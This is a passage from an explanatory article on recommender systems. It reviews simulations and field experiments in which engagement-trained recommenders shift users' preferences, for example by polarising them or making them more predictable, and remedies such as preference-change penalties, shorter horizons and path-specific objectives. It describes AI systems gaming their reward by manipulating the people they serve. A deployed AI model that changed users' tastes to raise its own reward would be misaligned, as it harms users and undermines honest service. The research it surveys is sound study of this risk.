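| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The planning policy got the most engagement and drove nearly all users to the same region of the circle. The items it led them to choose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty kept preferences much closer to the safe shifts, but it reduced engagement by 30%, to below the level of the unpenalised one-step policy. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, though a company would notice it.

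The penalised planner was trained to maximise the sum in the last column, so its high score shows that training worked but isn't evidence that the sum measures what is good for users.

A real platform would have to train and check policies with the learned user model. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalised policy still scored far higher than the unpenalised one, 15.52 to 3.36. But the learned model estimated the unpenalised policy's score at 7.17, more than twice its true score. A policy trained against a model can exploit the model's errors, so the check was least reliable for the unpenalised policy, where it was needed most.

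The penalty would also discourage welcome changes, such as a new taste for opera, as much as harmful ones, such as a growing appetite for outrage. Carroll and colleagues accept this as a drawback of being cautious, and say that they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences fixed. The random recommender that stands in for having no recommender isn't neutral either, because a stream of random items also influences people.

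### Looking less far ahead

A simpler remedy is to shorten the horizon by lowering the discount factor γ. In the calculation with the strongly left-wing user, polarising her first raises expected clicks by half without discounting. At γ = 0.9, the best plan of this kind starts with five right-wing items and gains about 3%. At γ = 0.8, it gains nothing.

At a discount factor of γ = 0.8, a reward ten recommendations ahead keeps 11% of its value, so the system would ignore most lasting benefits along with most opportunities to tamper. Kuaishou's retention reward discounts only between sessions, so a return visit twenty sessions later keeps 36% of its weight, which leaves far more time for a change in tastes to increase the reward.

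Systems that maximize only immediate reward also change people. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the one-step policy pushed preferences in the same direction as the planner, though less strongly. Its objective did not reward this push, which was a side effect of serving current tastes.

Selection among short-sighted systems can also restore the incentive to change users. In a 2020 simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, neural networks learn only to predict immediate interest, but copies of the best-scoring networks periodically replace the worst. Networks that happen to have made their users more predictable score better and are copied more often. Repeated A/B tests on long-term engagement could have the same effect on a platform, even if each recommender under test optimizes only for the next step.

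Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a compromise in which the component that serves the user doesn't plan, but components that represent others, such as content creators, may. They haven't tested it.

### Removing the incentive to influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, aim for a system that gains nothing by changing users' preferences but may still respond when those preferences change. They call part of the state, such as a user's political beliefs, "delicate" if designers can't easily say what it should be and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm.

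Their objective gives an action credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part, here the user's preferences. To score a recommendation, the designer calculates later rewards as if those preferences had developed the way they would have after a default recommendation. The default can come from a trusted policy or from a rule for how preferences normally evolve. The simplest option is to assume that preferences don't change.

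With documentaries as the default, starting with an outrage clip earns at most 0.70 in total, 0.30 now and up to 0.40 later, because the calculation leaves out the taste that the clip creates. Starting with a documentary earns 0.80, so the system chooses that. But if a friend gets the user interested in outrage clips, the system will start showing them. A penalty based on the user's initial preferences would discourage this.

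Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in Krueger's simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. In the simulation, users become more interested in the topics they see, and those who click become more loyal and visit more often. The new objective slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time. Krueger's remedy, which moves each learner to a different group of users at every step, reduced drift at first. But it also made the networks more accurate in the long run, and the drift ended up larger.

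None of the methods stopped the drift, which occurred even under random recommendations. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, and in this simulation that is enough to change them. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that unintended influence rarely does harm. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of an unstable state, in which the content that most interests a person, given her current views, may also radicalise her.

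The objective is also hard to compute. Over more than one step, experiments can't identify the effect it depends on, because nobody can observe a user who watched one video but whose tastes developed as if she had watched another. The designer has to use a simulator or make further assumptions, and also needs some measurement of the delicate state.

Someone must also decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues leave loyalty out because, they argue, a recommender may fairly earn it through good service. For a retention reward, this is the most important choice, because if loyalty is acceptable however the system produces it, the objective does nothing to discourage compulsive checking.

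### Users who choose what they don't want

Engagement can be a misleading measure of what users want even if recommendations don't change them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants to make users happy but sees only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side, which continues whenever an item appeals to it, and a reflective side, whose preferences count as the user's real ones. The reflective side decides whether to visit, but during a session it can leave only when the current item doesn't appeal to the impulsive side.

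The model has four quantities. An item is worth v on average to the reflective side while it is still interested, and the time would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side stays interested with probability q. The impulsive side carries on with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, as with potato chips. If the user visits, then on average

net value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

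items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the time until her reflective side wants to stop. The second covers the time after that, when she is unable to stop. The table uses invented values, v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.90, p = 0 | 10 | 5 |
| q = 0.90, p = 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| q = 0.90, p = 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
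| q = 0.90, p = 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| q = 0.933, p = 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

The last two rows have the same session length, so the platform can't tell a user who gained a lot from one who gained nothing. If it keeps raising p, sessions get longer until the net value falls below zero, and then the user abruptly stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey".

Moreish content isn't always bad in this model. If the average value of an item also rises with p, say v = 1.5 + p, the net value peaks at a p of about 0.68, with 12 items per session. As p rises further, sessions grow to 24 items, where the net value is back to zero.

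In this model, a return visit shows only that a session's net value to the user is at least zero. A retention reward would keep the platform from pushing that value below zero, but it wouldn't distinguish 7.5 from 0.1. It would work even less well if the user's impulsive side also decided when to open the app.

Penalties on preference change don't help here, because the user's preferences never change. Carroll and colleagues' method also infers preferences from choices, so it would treat her impulsive choices as what she wants. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest adding other data to the behavioural record, even in small amounts. Survey answers are an obvious candidate, even though they are sparse.

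### What ranking does to people in field experiments

How much recommendations change people seems to depend on the content, the outcome and the length of exposure. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 Americans on a site that imitated YouTube. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from lists of four recommendations. Three of the four recommendations shared the slant of the video just watched in one group, compared with two in the other.

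The slanted lists changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos in what liberals watched rose by 6 percentage points, and in what conservatives watched it fell by 12. Policy attitudes, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly moved, although the studies could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Only two effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests, both in the same minimum-wage study. Conservatives moved 0.03 in a conservative direction, and moderates who began with a conservative video moved 0.05. In the fourth experiment, sequences of increasingly extreme videos had no more effect on policy attitudes than sequences that stayed equally extreme throughout.

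People spent only 23 minutes on the site on average, and the recommendations weren't personalised. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, susceptible groups.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,256 X users, recruited during the 2024 presidential campaign. The experiments targeted hostile content instead of political slant. A browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them down the feed in one experiment and up in the other. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the detailed results.

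After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an outside expert said that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, whereas targeting animosity has a measurable effect, but cautioned against generalising from a heated election campaign.

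Neither experiment tested a reinforcement learner trained for retention. Liu and colleagues set the mix of recommendations by a fixed rule, and Piccardi and colleagues rearranged X's existing feed. Both measured whether exposure changes people, but tampering also requires that the changed people earn the system more reward. The X experiment found no significant effect on sessions, time spent, likes or reposts. If hostility towards the other party doesn't increase engagement, creating it would add little to a recommender's reward. But the measurements were imprecise. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and even this difference wasn't significant.

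A longer experiment suggests that some changes last. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Their feelings towards the parties didn't change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it, perhaps because they kept following accounts it had led them to. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who hadn't in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

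Recommendations can change which accounts a user follows. The list of followed accounts is a lasting part of the state, and a platform can observe it directly, so a planning system could learn to use it. The list also complicates Carroll and colleagues' idea of a natural shift, because a platform that measured how preferences develop under random recommendations would be starting with people its earlier algorithms had already changed.
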